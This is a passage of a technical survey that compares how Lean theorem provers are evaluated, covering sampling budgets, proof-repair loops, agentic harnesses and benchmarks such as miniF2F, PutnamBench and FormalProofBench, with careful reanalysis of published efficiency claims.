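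Reasoning uses tokens more efficiently at larger budgets, but not at small ones. A single DeepSeek sample with reasoning solves 58.6% of the problems, while eight samples without reasoning solve 63.1% with fewer tokens in total. Sixteen samples with reasoning solve 73.0% with about 72,000 tokens per theorem, while 1,024 samples without reasoning solve 73.2% with about 450,000.

Li and colleagues therefore trained the models to reason only when a problem seemed to require it. The DeepSeek version reasoned in 14.8% of its attempts, which cut the average length from 4,488 tokens to 1,186 and lowered pass@32 by only 0.4 points. EconProver-GD combines this method with the eight prefixes. Its pass@16 is slightly lower than the original model's pass@32, but it uses about an eighth of the tokens.

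A larger model also typically uses more computation per token. DeepSeek's 671B model is a mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each token, in this case about 37 billion parameters. With reasoning, it writes about 6,750 tokens per sample, about 50% more than the 7B model. Each of its samples therefore takes roughly eight times as much computation as one from the 7B model, and a fair comparison would match its 32 samples with about 256 from the smaller model. With that many samples, the smaller model would score between 75.6% and 79.9%, still below the larger model's 82.4%.

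### Reading tree-search budgets

Papers usually state the budget of a step-by-step prover as a product, but the same letter can mean different things in different papers. For best-first search, which always extends the proof state that looks most promising, *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* writes the budget as N × S × T, for N separate searches, S tactics proposed at each expansion and T expansions per search. *REAL-Prover* (2025) writes the same three quantities as K × W × N, so its N is the number of expansions per search.

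DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 can use Monte Carlo tree search, which divides its effort between promising branches and little-explored ones. The budget is the number of searches multiplied by the number of model calls in each. The model's best result on miniF2F, 63.5%, used 32 × 6,400. Some later work writes this budget as 32 × 16 × 400. The total is still 204,800, but this form looks like a best-first search budget, in which each unit is a single tactic. In DeepSeek's search, each model call tries to write the whole rest of the proof.

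| Form of budget | Example | What the product counts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 8,192 | 8,192 whole proofs |
| Best-first search | 2,048 × 2 × 600 | up to 2.5 million single tactics |
| DeepSeek's tree search | 32 × 6,400 | 204,800 attempts to complete a proof |
| Seed-Prover's lightest mode | 8 × 8 | 8 proofs, each with up to 8 revisions |

Multiplying the factors also hides how many attempts are independent. Best-first budgets of 32 × 32 × 100 and 1 × 32 × 3,200 allow the same number of tactics, but the former allows 32 independent searches and the latter one long search. Only the first factor, the number of independent searches, can serve as k in pass@k.

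Some sample budgets combine attempts from several stages. Baba and colleagues report a budget of 260 for their system, which first tries to prove a theorem directly and then looks for helpful lemmas. The total consists of 100 attempts at the theorem, 20 at each of three lemmas, and 100 more at the theorem with the proven lemmas available. Half of the attempts at each stage are revisions of earlier ones, so the 260 samples are not all independent.

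REAP's score of 79.9% is a pass@32, but each of the 32 attempts is a tree search with 8,192 simulations, so one theorem can take up to 262,144 simulations. Wang and colleagues list this score beside pass@32 scores from models that write 32 whole proofs, and state that they did not equalize computation. Their full test took about three hours on 32 graphics processors and 800 ordinary processor cores, or about 24 minutes of graphics-processor time and ten hours of core time per theorem.

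Even the number of search steps is an unreliable measure of work. As REAP's model improved through reinforcement learning, it found proofs with fewer steps, but each step contained more operations and more calls to Lean's automated solvers, so counting steps would overstate the model's efficiency.

### What saturation does to comparisons

Seed-Prover proved 243 of the 244 miniF2F test problems (99.6%). It failed on an algebra problem from the 2007 Olympiad shortlist, even in its heaviest mode, which can spend days on one problem and starts by generating thousands of conjectures to prove or refute. All its modes include repair, so the result does not belong on the sampling curves above. But it shows that at most one statement in that version of the test set is unprovable. Faulty statements are therefore unlikely to explain why Goedel's 32B model levels off at 92%, unless its version of the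 benchmark had considerably more of them.

Near the ceiling, very few problems separate one prover from another. An eightfold increase in samples, from 1,024 to 8,192, let Goedel's 32B model solve just one more problem. Suppose one prover solves all 244 problems and another solves 239, or 98.0%. If two equally good provers differed on five problems, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that the same prover solved all five, so this difference is not significant at the usual 5% level. The weaker prover would have to miss at least six problems for the difference to be significant.

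PutnamBench gave strong provers more room for a while, with Seed-Prover solving 331 of 657 problems in 2025, but it is now saturated too.

miniF2F can still separate small provers on small budgets. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues listed pass@32 scores between 75.6% and 86.1% for whole-proof models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, so even the best of these left 34 problems unsolved. Another option is to fix the pass rate and compare what it costs to reach it. Goedel's 8B model and EconProver-GD are almost tied at 84%, but one uses 394,000 tokens per theorem and the other 46,000.

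## Specialised provers given repair rounds

Several developers of specialised provers have tested the same model with and without repair. Their headline comparisons usually give both runs the same number of chains, so the run with repair gets more candidates and more tokens. Most of the papers give enough detail to redo the comparison with equal budgets.

### Goedel-Prover-V2 with two repair rounds

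Lin and colleagues trained Goedel-Prover-V2 to repair proofs as well as write them. During reinforcement learning, the model had to write a complete proof for half the prompts and correct a failed one for the other half. In the standard test on miniF2F, adding two repair rounds to each of 32 chains raises the 32B model's pass rate from 88.1% to 90.4% and the 8B model's from 84.6% to 86.7%. On PutnamBench, the 32B model solves 57 problems with repair and 43 without.

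With two repair rounds, 32 chains can produce 96 candidates. Without repair, the 32B model reaches 89.8% with 64 samples and 90.5% with 128. The table therefore compares repair with plain sampling at the same number of candidates, for every budget that Lin and colleagues tested with repair. The plain scores are interpolated from the scores at the two nearest published budgets.

| Chains | Candidates (at most) | 32B with repair | 32B plain | 8B with repair | 8B plain |
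|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 96 | 90.4% | 90.2% | 86.7% | 86.3% |
| 64 | 192 | 91.4% | 90.8% | 86.9% | 86.8% |
| 128 | 384 | 91.9% | 91.4% | 87.4% | 87.2% |
| 256 | 768 | 92.3% | 91.7% | 88.0% | 87.7% |
| 512 | 1,536 | 92.4% | 91.9% | 88.5% | 88.3% |
| 1,024 | 3,072 | 92.6% | 92.1% | 89.3% | 89.0% |

For the 32B model at 32 chains, repair keeps only 0.2 points of its original 2.3-point advantage, or about half a theorem. At larger budgets the advantage is 0.5 or 0.6 points, slightly more than one theorem. For the 8B model it is 0.1 to 0.4 points, and 32 chains score slightly higher than 128 plain samples (86.5%). No single row is convincing, since the published scores at 32 chains have margins of 0.2 to 0.8 points. Repair scores higher in all twelve comparisons, but this is weaker evidence than twelve independent results would be, because a model's scores at different budgets probably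 share samples.

Counting candidates also biases the comparison somewhat against repair, because a repair is usually shorter than a first attempt. 32 chains have the same total token limit as about 43 plain samples. With 43 samples, the 32B model would score about 88.8% and the 8B model about 85.2%. Repair would still lead by about 1.5 points for both models, or roughly four theorems.

On PutnamBench, Lin and colleagues report the 32B model's plain score only at 32 samples, so how much it gains from more samples is uncertain. DeepSeek's 671B model solved 22 problems with 32 samples and 33 with 128. Baba and colleagues list 18 and 22 for Goedel's 8B model at the same sample counts. If the 32B model improved at one of these two rates, it would solve between 50 and 59 problems with 96 plain samples. It solved 57 with repair, which is within that range. When the token limits match, it would get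 43 plain samples and solve only 45 to 47 problems, so repair still looks clearly better on that comparison.

Other papers can omit the use of repair when they cite these results. Baba and colleagues' comparison of provers on PutnamBench lists Goedel's score of 57 as a whole-proof result with a sample budget of 32, and its best score, 86, with a budget of 184. Both scores come from runs with repair. With two repair rounds per chain, the run with a budget of 184 could submit up to 552 candidates per problem.

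### Longer chains and the value of the error message

Lin and colleagues also tested their models on miniF2F with up to five repair rounds, raising the standard limit of 40,000 tokens per chain to a context of 128,000 to give repairs more room. They did this with YaRN, which extends a model's context beyond the length it was trained on. With 32 chains, the 32B model averaged 92.7%, slightly more than its 92.2% with 8,192 plain samples.

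This is better evidence for repair than the standard test. Thirty-two chains with five repair rounds produce at most 192 candidates. The same number of plain samples would score about 90.8%, and 64 chains with two rounds, also 192 candidates, score 91.4%. The five-round chains score about two points higher than plain sampling, a difference of four to five theorems, with a lower combined token limit (4.1 million against 5.8 million). Part of the gain may come from the longer context, if it also let first attempts run past 30,000 tokens.

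Lin and colleagues repeated the extended test with parts of the repair prompt missing. The pass rate fell significantly without the error messages and slightly without the model's earlier reasoning. Every version had the same repair budget, so a shortage of attempts cannot explain these drops. The test may still overstate how much information the messages carry, because the model was trained on prompts that contained them. First and colleagues avoided this problem in *Baldur* by training a separate repair model without error messages. It also did worse than the model trained with them.

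The model may have been undertrained in repair. During reinforcement learning, its pass@32 without repair levelled off, while its pass@32 with repair kept rising. Lin and colleagues suggest that the earlier training stages had too few good examples of repair.

Repair can also be limited to the part of a proof that failed. Lean's `extract_goal` tactic turns an unsolved goal into a separate theorem, the prover tries to prove that theorem alone, and the harness inserts any successful proof into the original one. On miniF2F, this raised the pass rate by one to two percentage points for the same amortized budget.

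### What repair costs in tokens

Token limits are only a rough guide to how many tokens a prover uses, because most attempts stop well short of them. Li and colleagues measured attempt lengths on miniF2F for EconProver. For Goedel's 8B model, a first candidate averaged 12,300 tokens and each repair 3,700. A chain with two repairs therefore uses about 19,700 tokens, or half its limit, and 32 such chains use about as many tokens as 51 plain samples. This calculation assumes every chain uses both repairs, so it overstates the total if some chains succeed early.

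In these tests, repair raised the pass rate from 84.4% to 86.0%. According to the published sampling curve, increasing the number of plain samples from 32 to 51 would add about one percentage point without repair. That leaves a gain of roughly 0.6 points from repair, or one or two theorems, which is less than the comparison by token limits suggested.

Repair adds proportionally more tokens when a prover writes short first attempts. EconProver-GD, the economical version of the same 8B model, averages 2,900 tokens for a first candidate and 3,600 for each repair. A chain with two repairs is therefore 3.5 times as long as the first candidate alone, compared with 1.6 times for the original model. With 16 chains, repair raised EconProver-GD's pass rate from 84.0% to 86.0%, but the fair baseline is 56 plain samples, which use about the same number of tokens.

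With repair, EconProver-GD and the original model both reach a pass rate of 86.0%, but EconProver-GD uses about 162,000 tokens per theorem and the original uses about 630,000. Most of the reduction comes from shorter first attempts and fewer chains.

### How many drafts to write before repairing

Harnesses also differ in which failed proofs they repair. Goedel's standard harness repairs every chain. Prover Agent, by Baba and colleagues, first writes up to 50 independent drafts. Before each draft, a general reasoning model writes a proof in ordinary language to guide the prover. If all 50 drafts fail, the harness repairs only the one with the fewest Lean errors, revising it up to 50 times and starting each time from the latest version.

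With Goedel's 8B model as the prover, the 50 drafts proved 84.4% of miniF2F, and the revisions added three theorems, raising the total to 85.7%. With DeepSeek's 7B model, the drafts proved 79.9%, and the revisions added five theorems, raising the total to 82.0%. All eight additions were AMC problems or algebra problems from the MATH collection. Several problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad and AIME remained unsolved after the revisions.

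To find out whether the same number of further drafts would have done as well, Baba and colleagues varied how many drafts the system wrote before it began repairing:

| Drafts before repair | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 or 10 | still below plain sampling after 100 revisions |
| 50 | better than continuing to sample |
| 100 | almost the same final score as with 50 |

Drafting alone brought little further improvement after about 80 samples. The results suggest that repair works best once the gains from sampling have levelled off and the harness has a good draft to start from. A single chain of revisions depends heavily on its first draft, because each revision carries over the previous plan.

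The harness uses the number of errors as an easily computed measure of how close a draft is to a valid proof. As the number of drafts rose from 1 to 50, the best draft's error count fell, and with 50 drafts most selected proofs had only one or two errors. Baba and colleagues acknowledge that one error can hide a difficult mathematical gap. Lean may also report only the first of several independent mistakes, as Wang and colleagues warn in one of their prompts. The ablation did not compare picking the draft with the fewest errors to picking one at random, so it cannot separate the benefit of the selection rule from the benefit of writing more drafts.

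Repair compares slightly better when the budget is counted in model calls rather than proofs. Each new draft needs two calls, one for the informal proof and one for the formal version, while each revision needs only one. The whole pipeline, including its lemmas, uses 344 model calls for 260 proof attempts. Baba and colleagues compare this total with the 512 calls of their plain Goedel baseline. The baseline scored 85.7% and the full system 86.5%.

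That baseline may be too low. The rerun of Goedel's model, like Prover Agent, had a limit of 16,384 tokens including the prompt, whereas Lin and colleagues allowed 30,000 for the first attempt alone. The model's attempts average more than 12,000 tokens, so the lower limit probably cut off some of the longer ones. With 64 samples, the rerun scored 83.3%, compared with 86.1% in the original test.

The harness can also switch between drafting and repairing throughout the run. *Compile to Compress* (Li, Tian and Wang, 2026) treats the choice as a search through a tree, with the theorem as the root and every failed proof as a node. At each step the harness picks either the root, which produces a fresh draft, or a failed proof, which produces a revision of that proof. Each draft or revision uses one unit of a shared budget, normally 64 per theorem.

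In the simplest version, the harness picks every node with equal probability. The tree has one node at the first step, two at the second and so on, so the expected number of fresh drafts in 64 attempts is

```
1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/64 ≈ 4.7
```

The remaining 59 or so attempts are revisions. This mix of few drafts and many repairs is close to the setting that worked badly for Prover Agent, although the tree search can divide its revisions among several drafts and return to the theorem at any time. A second version trains a model to estimate which node is most promising. Its training examples rank later proofs in a successful chain above earlier ones, and the theorem without a proof above failed proofs that never led to a success. The estimate can therefore lead the harness to abandon a draft and start again.

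Li, Tian and Wang also shorten the repair prompt to only the theorem, the latest failed proof and its error messages, so it does not grow as the chain gets longer. They argue that this is enough because many different proofs fail in the same few ways. For one Kimina prover, three kinds of message accounted for 52% of the errors on miniF2F: `linarith` could not find a contradiction, the proof used an unknown name, or it left goals unsolved. A repair learned on one theorem may therefore help with another. However, two proofs can produce the same `linarith` message for unrelated reasons, for instance because one lacks a lemma and the other is trying to prove something false.

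To train each prover, the researchers paired its failed proofs with its correct proofs of the same theorems and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write an analysis linking each pair. They then trained the prover further on its own successful repairs. Since extra training could raise the pass rate by itself, they also trained the same provers on about twice as many examples without any repair, as a control. They report that learning to repair improved both provers, Kimina's 8B model and Goedel's 32B model. Without repair, Kimina's original model solved 10 PutnamBench problems whether it was given 64, 128 or 256 samples, so it had little to gain from more sampling alone.

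### Measuring repair by itself

A full loop tests proof writing and proof repair together. Wang and colleagues isolate repair with APRIL, their collection of deliberately damaged proofs, which includes about 249,000 for training. About 60% of the examples have one theorem replaced by a similar one, and 24% have the wrong tactics. In the rest, a language model has filled in one or more deleted lines incorrectly.

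Training on APRIL more than doubled the repair rate of Goedel's 8B model, from 15.5% to 34.6%, which is higher than the 26.8% of the untrained 32B model. The improvement varied greatly with the type of error:

| Type of error | Goedel 8B before training | Goedel 8B after training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tactic | 19.6% | 41.7% |
| Wrong theorem | 12.7% | 36.8% |
| One line filled in by a model | 20.0% | 18.5% |
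| Several lines filled in by a model | 19.4% | 20.8% |

Nearly all the gain was on errors that a program had introduced by substitution. The model may have learned to recognize and reverse these substitutions. Training made almost no difference on errors written by a language model, which are probably closer to what a prover produces in a real repair loop. The test set has only 344 such errors, so a small effect can't be ruled out.

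This training also taught the models to explain each error. Training on repair alone gave slightly better repairs (36.7% for the same Goedel model), but the explanations can help another model. DeepSeek repaired 29% of the proofs when it had explanations from a trained 4B model, compared with 4% with explanations from the untrained version.

*ProofRepairBench* is a smaller test of the same skill, with 127 difficult repair problems in Lean. It compares several language models, each with different repair strategies. Its premise is that whole proofs written in one attempt are rarely free of errors but may need only small corrections.

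*Fix, Not Just Resample* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) uses the APRIL-trained 4B model as the repair model in a prover that searches step by step. A small model proposes K tactics for each proof state, and when Lean rejects a tactic, the repair model may revise it up to R times. The test set was 1,990 theorems from LeanDojo, a benchmark drawn from Mathlib.

For the same number of tactics per state, repair always helped. With five tactics, one repair round raised the share of theorems proved from 29.9% to 33.5%, but it raised the average time per theorem from 116 to 192 seconds because the repair model is much slower than the model that proposes tactics. Eight tactics without repair took slightly longer, 201 seconds, and proved more, 34.8%. Three tactics with one repair round took 84 seconds and proved 23.8%, while interpolating between the runs without repair gives about 25% for the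 same time.

Repair did better when the search was very narrow. With one tactic per state, a repair round added less than a second and raised the pass rate from 7.1% to 9.0%. One rejected tactic can end the whole attempt in such a search, so repairing it is valuable. The first repair provided 84 to 96% of the total gain at each setting. Deng and colleagues found that the repair model mostly fixed shallow errors in running a tactic and rarely fixed deeper ones such as type mismatches.

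### Repairs that are really new proofs

A prover may ignore the failed proof in its prompt and write a new one. While looking for ways to build their dataset, Wang and colleagues gave failed proofs from a small Kimina model to Goedel's 8B model, which typically started from scratch and produced a proof with a different structure. If the new proof passes, it is counted as a successful repair, although the process is closer to a fresh retry with a longer prompt. If this happens often, it would help explain why two rounds of repair raise the pass rate on miniF2F little more than two extra samples do.

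In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B model to shorten Lean proofs and sampled 64 shorter versions of each proof. When a version failed to compile, they gave it and its error messages to Goedel's 32B model for repair.

| | miniF2F | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|
| Shortened versions that compiled | 7,852 of 12,416 | 1,288 of 4,800 |
| Failed versions successfully repaired | 2,840 of 4,564 | 613 of 3,512 |
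| Repairs shorter than the best version already found | 137 | 11 |

On miniF2F, Goedel-Prover-V2 repaired 62% of the failed attempts to shorten proofs, but fewer than 5% of these repairs helped with shortening. The repaired proofs averaged 644 tokens, or 576 after a program removed redundant steps, while the original proofs in the test averaged 334. Sampling more shortened versions worked better than repair. The high repair rate is unsurprising, because Goedel-Prover-V2 had itself written the original proofs of all these theorems.

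A harness can discourage rewriting by limiting what the model may change. Khrulev (2026), in *BlueprintRepair*, tested this on 142 failures deliberately introduced into proofs organized as a network of lemmas. The model either made small edits of prescribed kinds, patched the source text, or rewrote the whole file, with the same feedback and budget in each case. For failures confined to one place, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general-purpose model, solved almost the same number with each method. Patching used 1.3 times as many tokens per solved case as the prescribed edits, and rewriting used about twice as many.

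### The claim that repair is 32 to 128 times as efficient

Wang and colleagues cite *Seed-Prover* in their introduction for the claim that iterative refinement with compiler feedback is 32 to 128 times more efficient than pass@k. The figure appears to come from that paper's account of a single problem, the second from the 2022 International Mathematical Olympiad, and the paper does not state such a ratio as a general result.

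Seed-Prover solved this problem in its light mode, which runs 8 to 16 chains with 8 to 16 revisions each. *Seed-Prover* treats this as equivalent to 64 to 256 whole proofs. Without revisions, the model solved the problem only with a budget of 8,192 samples, which is 32 to 128 times as many. That range reflects the different sizes of the light mode, not the spread of results over many problems.

A precise ratio cannot be estimated from one problem. If the prover succeeded once in 8,192 plain samples, its true success rate could plausibly be between about 1 in 1,500 and 1 in 300,000. *Seed-Prover* also presents the problem as an example of what the light mode can do, and examples chosen for that purpose tend to show a large benefit. The light mode also includes the model's summaries of its own earlier attempts, so the benefit cannot be attributed to compiler feedback alone.

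With repair, the 8B Goedel model matches its scores from about four times as many plain samples, over the whole range from 32 to 1,024 chains. Since repair uses up to three times as many candidates, its efficiency per candidate is only 1.2 to 1.8 times that of plain sampling. For the 32B model at 32 chains, the figure is also about 1.2.

The ratios are much larger where the 32B model's sampling curve is nearly flat. With repair, 256 chains score 92.3%, more than the model reaches with 8,192 plain samples, so repair looks more than ten times as efficient per candidate. In the extended test, with at most 192 candidates, the ratio exceeds 40, but the lead over 8,192 plain samples is only half a point, or about one theorem. The ratio is large mainly because thousands of extra plain samples add almost nothing at that level. Pass rates at the same budget are a more useful measure of what repair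 adds. At 192 candidates, they are 92.7% with repair and about 90.8% without.

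## General-purpose models in long repair loops

Two rounds of repair add only a point or two to the score of a specialized prover that already proves most of miniF2F. General-purpose models gain far more from repair loops because they rarely write a complete Lean proof without feedback. *HILBERT* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025) lists two miniF2F results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both using 16,384 model calls per theorem. The model proved 49.1% of the theorems with independent attempts and 95.9% within Delta Prover, a system in which it splits theorems into parts and repairs its failed proofs.

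The contrast is sharper on the 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition. *LEAP* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, without feedback, proved none of them in 128 attempts at each. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) report that the same model proved all 12 in their loop, at an average cost of $7.12 per problem. The budgets of the two tests were not matched, but after 1,536 failed attempts in total, a few more without feedback seem unlikely to have helped much.

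Delta Prover also breaks theorems into parts, and h1 also searches Mathlib, so neither comparison isolates the value of Lean's error messages.

### AxProverBase, one component at a time

Requena and colleagues built AxProverBase to find out which parts of such a system matter. Each iteration has four steps:

1. The model reads the theorem, its latest attempt with Lean's response, and its own notes. It may run one batch of searches, in Mathlib or on the web, before it writes a proof.
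2. Lean compiles the proof. If the model left gaps marked `sorry`, the harness returns the goals that remain open there.
3. If the proof compiles without gaps, new axioms or tactics such as `apply?`, another model call checks that the theorem is still the original one and looks for tricks.
4. After a failure, the model updates its notes.

Requena and colleagues tested the components on 100 randomly chosen PutnamBench problems, using Claude Opus 4.5. They began with plain sampling and added one component at a time. Showing the model its last attempt and Lean's response produced the largest gain, followed by memory of older attempts and then search tools. When the memory consisted of notes instead of a record of the last five attempts, the model proved 7% more theorems at a 20% lower total cost, with half the variation between runs.

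With plain sampling, all four models compared (Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash) had a pass@20 of around 5%, or about five of the 100 problems.

The ablation measures budget by the number of proofs written, but an iteration of the loop takes more work than a plain sample because it includes searches and note-taking. A plain sample also had to be a complete proof, while the loop's prompt encouraged the model to leave gaps and use Lean to find out what remained to prove. Some of the first gain may therefore come from letting the model work in stages. Still, the pass rate for plain sampling rose so slowly that a few times as many samples would not have closed the gap.

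### What the gap between Claude and Gemini measures

Inside the repair loop, the Claude models proved about three times as many theorems as the Gemini models, although all four models had done equally badly without it. The gap seems to have a more ordinary cause than Claude being much better at using feedback, judging by the error counts.

Requena and colleagues recorded the first error in every failed attempt. For Gemini 3 Flash, 56% of these errors were bad imports, where the file tried to load a module that Lean could not find. The figure was 33% for Gemini 3 Pro, 1.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.4% for Opus 4.5. The Gemini models often used module names from older versions of Mathlib, or invented them, even though the prompt stated the version. A bad import stops Lean before it reaches the proof, so the diagnostic contains nothing about the mathematics. If Flash failed 50 times on a problem,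 only about 22 attempts would have produced useful feedback.

A harness can remove this kind of error completely. In h1, the working file already imports all of Mathlib, and the model edits only what follows. Moalla and colleagues ran AxProverBase and h1 on the same 100 problems with a limit of $20 per problem. Gemini 3 Flash solved 18 in AxProverBase and 69 in h1. It solved fewer problems than Opus 4.5 in AxProverBase, as before, but solved more than Opus 4.5 in h1.

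Bad imports explain at most part of the difference between 18 and 69. They caused 42.2% of AxProverBase's failed compilations in the rerun. But h1's model also makes small edits instead of rewriting the proof, and it can search or test a fragment at any point, whereas AxProverBase allows one batch of searches per proof. h1 solved 49 problems with the same model but without its search tools, REPL or connection to Lean's language server. Moalla and colleagues also had more reason to tune their own system than AxProverBase.

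The threefold gap therefore applies only to these four models in one harness. It is a good reason to choose Claude for AxProverBase, but poor evidence about which model is better at proving theorems or repairing proofs.

### What counts as one attempt

Requena and colleagues ran their full evaluation of AxProverBase with Opus 4.5, allowing up to 32,000 tokens of reasoning per proof and 50 iterations per run. It proved 54.7% of PutnamBench at pass@1, meaning one run per problem. That run can submit up to 50 candidate proofs, and it makes about 100 model calls if every iteration fails, because the model also updates its notes each time.

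*Eureka* (2026) uses "attempt" even more broadly, to mean the whole conversation of a lead model and its helpers. One accepted attempt in h1 went through 1,123 rounds in which the model summarized its progress and started again, and another took 95 hours. Moalla and colleagues point out that pass@1 for such a system is a curve that rises with the budget.

A single attempt by Hilbert, the system of Varambally and colleagues, can include many model calls. Hilbert combines a general-purpose model (Gemini 2.5 Pro in Hilbert's best version) with a specialized prover, Goedel-Prover-V2-32B. The prover first writes four candidate proofs. If all four fail, the general model searches Mathlib, writes a proof in ordinary language and turns it into a Lean outline with gaps. The prover tries to fill each gap four times, and then the general model tries up to six times, with several corrections per try.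 Hilbert breaks any remaining gap into smaller ones in the same way, down to five levels. Its successful PutnamBench proofs took 5,352 model calls on average, but the median was 817, so a few hard problems account for most of the calls.

Hilbert's better-known score on PutnamBench, 462 of 660 problems (70.0%), came from several retries per problem, and Varambally and colleagues did not track how much computation this took. They later reran the benchmark with only one attempt per problem and reached 55.9%. The retries therefore added about 93 solved problems.

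Requena and colleagues compare AxProverBase with Hilbert's pass@1 of 55.9%, although an earlier passage of their paper gives Hilbert's pass@1 as 45.9%. The lower figure is almost certainly a mistake, because Varambally and colleagues classify 290 failures in the rerun, which leaves about 56% of the 660 problems solved.

The two systems thus have nearly the same pass@1, but Hilbert used far more tokens. How many more depends on the comparison:

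| What the comparison covers | AxProverBase | Hilbert | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token limit per problem needed for each system's final score | 4.2 million | 1,880 million | about 450 |
| Token limit per problem needed to reach 54.7% | 4.2 million | hundreds of millions | about 100 |
| Average tokens per problem | 1.4 million (all problems) | 24.4 million (solved problems only) | about 17 |

The claim by Requena and colleagues that AxProverBase uses about 100 times fewer tokens refers to the second row. The ratio in the first row is larger because Hilbert needed several times as many tokens for its last percentage point. The averages in the third row are not strictly comparable, because Hilbert's leaves out the failures, which probably used the most tokens. They still suggest that the typical gap is much smaller than a factor of 450.

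None of these ratios isolates the effect of the loop's design. Opus 4.5 is newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the choice of model greatly affects the score. Hilbert's score falls to 13.3% when the open model gpt-oss-120b replaces Gemini.

### Benchmarks with a fixed harness

Some benchmarks avoid the problem by running every model in the same harness. For *FormalProofBench*, Ravi, Ying and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 problems in advanced undergraduate and graduate mathematics and kept them private so that models could not train on them. Each model gets each problem statement in English and in Lean, a search tool for Mathlib, a tool for running Lean code, and up to 40 turns to submit a proof. All models use the same version of Lean.

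| Model | Problems solved | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33.5% | $1.34 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.5% | $1.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.0% | $0.84 |
| GPT-5 | 17.0% | $0.89 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.0% | $0.33 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 12.5% | $0.05 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 7.0% | $0.21 |

The standard error for Opus 4.5 is 3.3 points, so its lead is clear. The next four models are within seven problems of each other, so their order could easily be due to chance. Even Opus 4.5's lead might not hold in another harness, as AxProverBase and h1 show.

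The amount of computation can vary under a 40-turn limit, because a turn can contain several tool calls and any amount of reasoning. Ravi and colleagues used each provider's default settings, and the cost per problem varied by a factor of 27. Budgets can also differ between harnesses that use a similar number of steps. Opus 4.5 cost $1.34 per problem in their study with 40 turns and an average of $12.60 in AxProverBase with 50 iterations, though the problems were different.

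Models also spent their turns differently. Some repeatedly searched for lemmas that do not exist, while stronger models tended to run code early. Ravi and colleagues conclude that frequent code execution correlates strongly with success, but they call the correlation modest in the caption of their plot. GPT-5 did well with very few executions, and Grok 4.1 Fast did badly with many.

Vals AI, the company behind FormalProofBench, also runs the ProofBench leaderboard. According to Epoch AI, the leaderboard uses a private set of 100 problems. Vals AI chooses one level of reasoning effort for each model. Harmonic's prover Aristotle runs in its own harness, and Epoch AI leaves it out of its chart for that or a similar reason. With 100 problems, the standard error of a score near 50% is five points, so small leads are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

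PutnamBench and Lean Eval fix much less:

| Benchmark | Fixed for everyone | Free to vary |
|---|---|---|
| FormalProofBench | tools, prompt, 40 turns, Lean version | length of reasoning, cost |
| ProofBench | tools, 40 turns, one effort setting per model | tokens, cost |
| PutnamBench | formal statements | model, harness, budget |
| Lean Eval | formal statements, Lean versions, final checker | model, harness, budget |

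A fixed harness suits a comparison of models, while an open benchmark shows what the best complete systems can do.

### One benchmark, two harnesses

A fixed harness can also go out of date. In the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) reran part of a benchmark for verified programming. Each of its 423 tasks gives a specification in Lean, and the model must write a program and prove that it meets the specification.

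The original harness was already a repair loop. It gave the model five tries and showed it the failed code and Lean's errors after each failure. Yao ran this harness with the model's reasoning switched off, then built a second one in which the model could reason before answering, search Mathlib, and continue one conversation instead of starting each try afresh. The second harness limited the number of model calls instead of tries, and each call could be a search or a submission.

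| Model | Original harness | New harness, 10 calls | New harness, 50 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 24.6% | 60.3% | 95.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14.7% | 29.6% | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.2% | 22.5% | 38.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.9% | 19.4% | – |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0% | 36.6% | 57.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.0% | 14.2% | 24.6% |

The first jump combines all three changes, so it doesn't show which one mattered most. GPT-5.4 spent most of its ten calls on searches and submitted only about 3.5 candidates, so the jump did not come from more checks. The second jump, from 10 to 50 calls, is easier to interpret because only the budget changed. GPT-5.4 went from solving three fifths of the tasks to nearly all of them.

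The models' ranking also changed. GPT-5.4-mini solved nothing in the original harness but overtook Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the new one. The software again accounts for part of the result. In the original harness, Sonnet often drafted several answers in one response, and the harness read only the first. In the new one, 1.8% of all runs crashed when reasoning used up the output limit, and 74% of these crashes were Sonnet's. They affected about 8% of Sonnet's tasks, slightly more than the seven points by which it trailed GPT-5.4-mini. Many of those tasks were probably hard, and Sonnet might have failed them anyway, but the crashes make the ranking uncertain.

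On the thesis's 62 tasks about arithmetic with very large numbers, GPT-5.4 solved 9, 3, 3, 5, 11, 11, 8, 2, 1 and 1 in successive blocks of five calls. If the attempts were independent, the number of newly solved tasks should tend to fall from block to block. The 22 solutions between calls 20 and 30 therefore suggest that earlier work in the conversation helped. Yao suspects that the model kept using a poor strategy for many turns and then switched. It may also have searched more at the start and submitted more later.

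A model in one long conversation may commit early to a bad plan, so Yao tested whether several shorter explorations would work better. A parent model called helpers, each with different advice and up to five turns. With 50 calls in total, GPT-5.4 solved 67.8% of the tasks this way, far below the 95.0% it solved in a single conversation. In a later version, the parent could resume a helper's full conversation. This version solved more tasks of medium difficulty than the single conversation and used fewer tokens, but it did worse on the hardest tasks.

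### One longer run or several shorter ones

Moalla and colleagues compared longer runs with repeated runs on open problems posed by Paul Erdős. On five of these problems, single runs of h1 with Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 82.5% of the time, at an average cost of $138 counting failed runs. Achieving at least that success rate with groups of three runs cost $202. But at larger budgets, repeated runs achieved higher success rates than a single run.

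This result covers only five problems, chosen because h1 and both versions of a rival system had each solved them at least once. On a sixth problem, the full version of the rival system succeeded, while all 16 runs of h1 ended in Lean timeouts. The best way to split a budget between longer runs and more runs probably depends on the problem, and repair does not always beat a fresh start.

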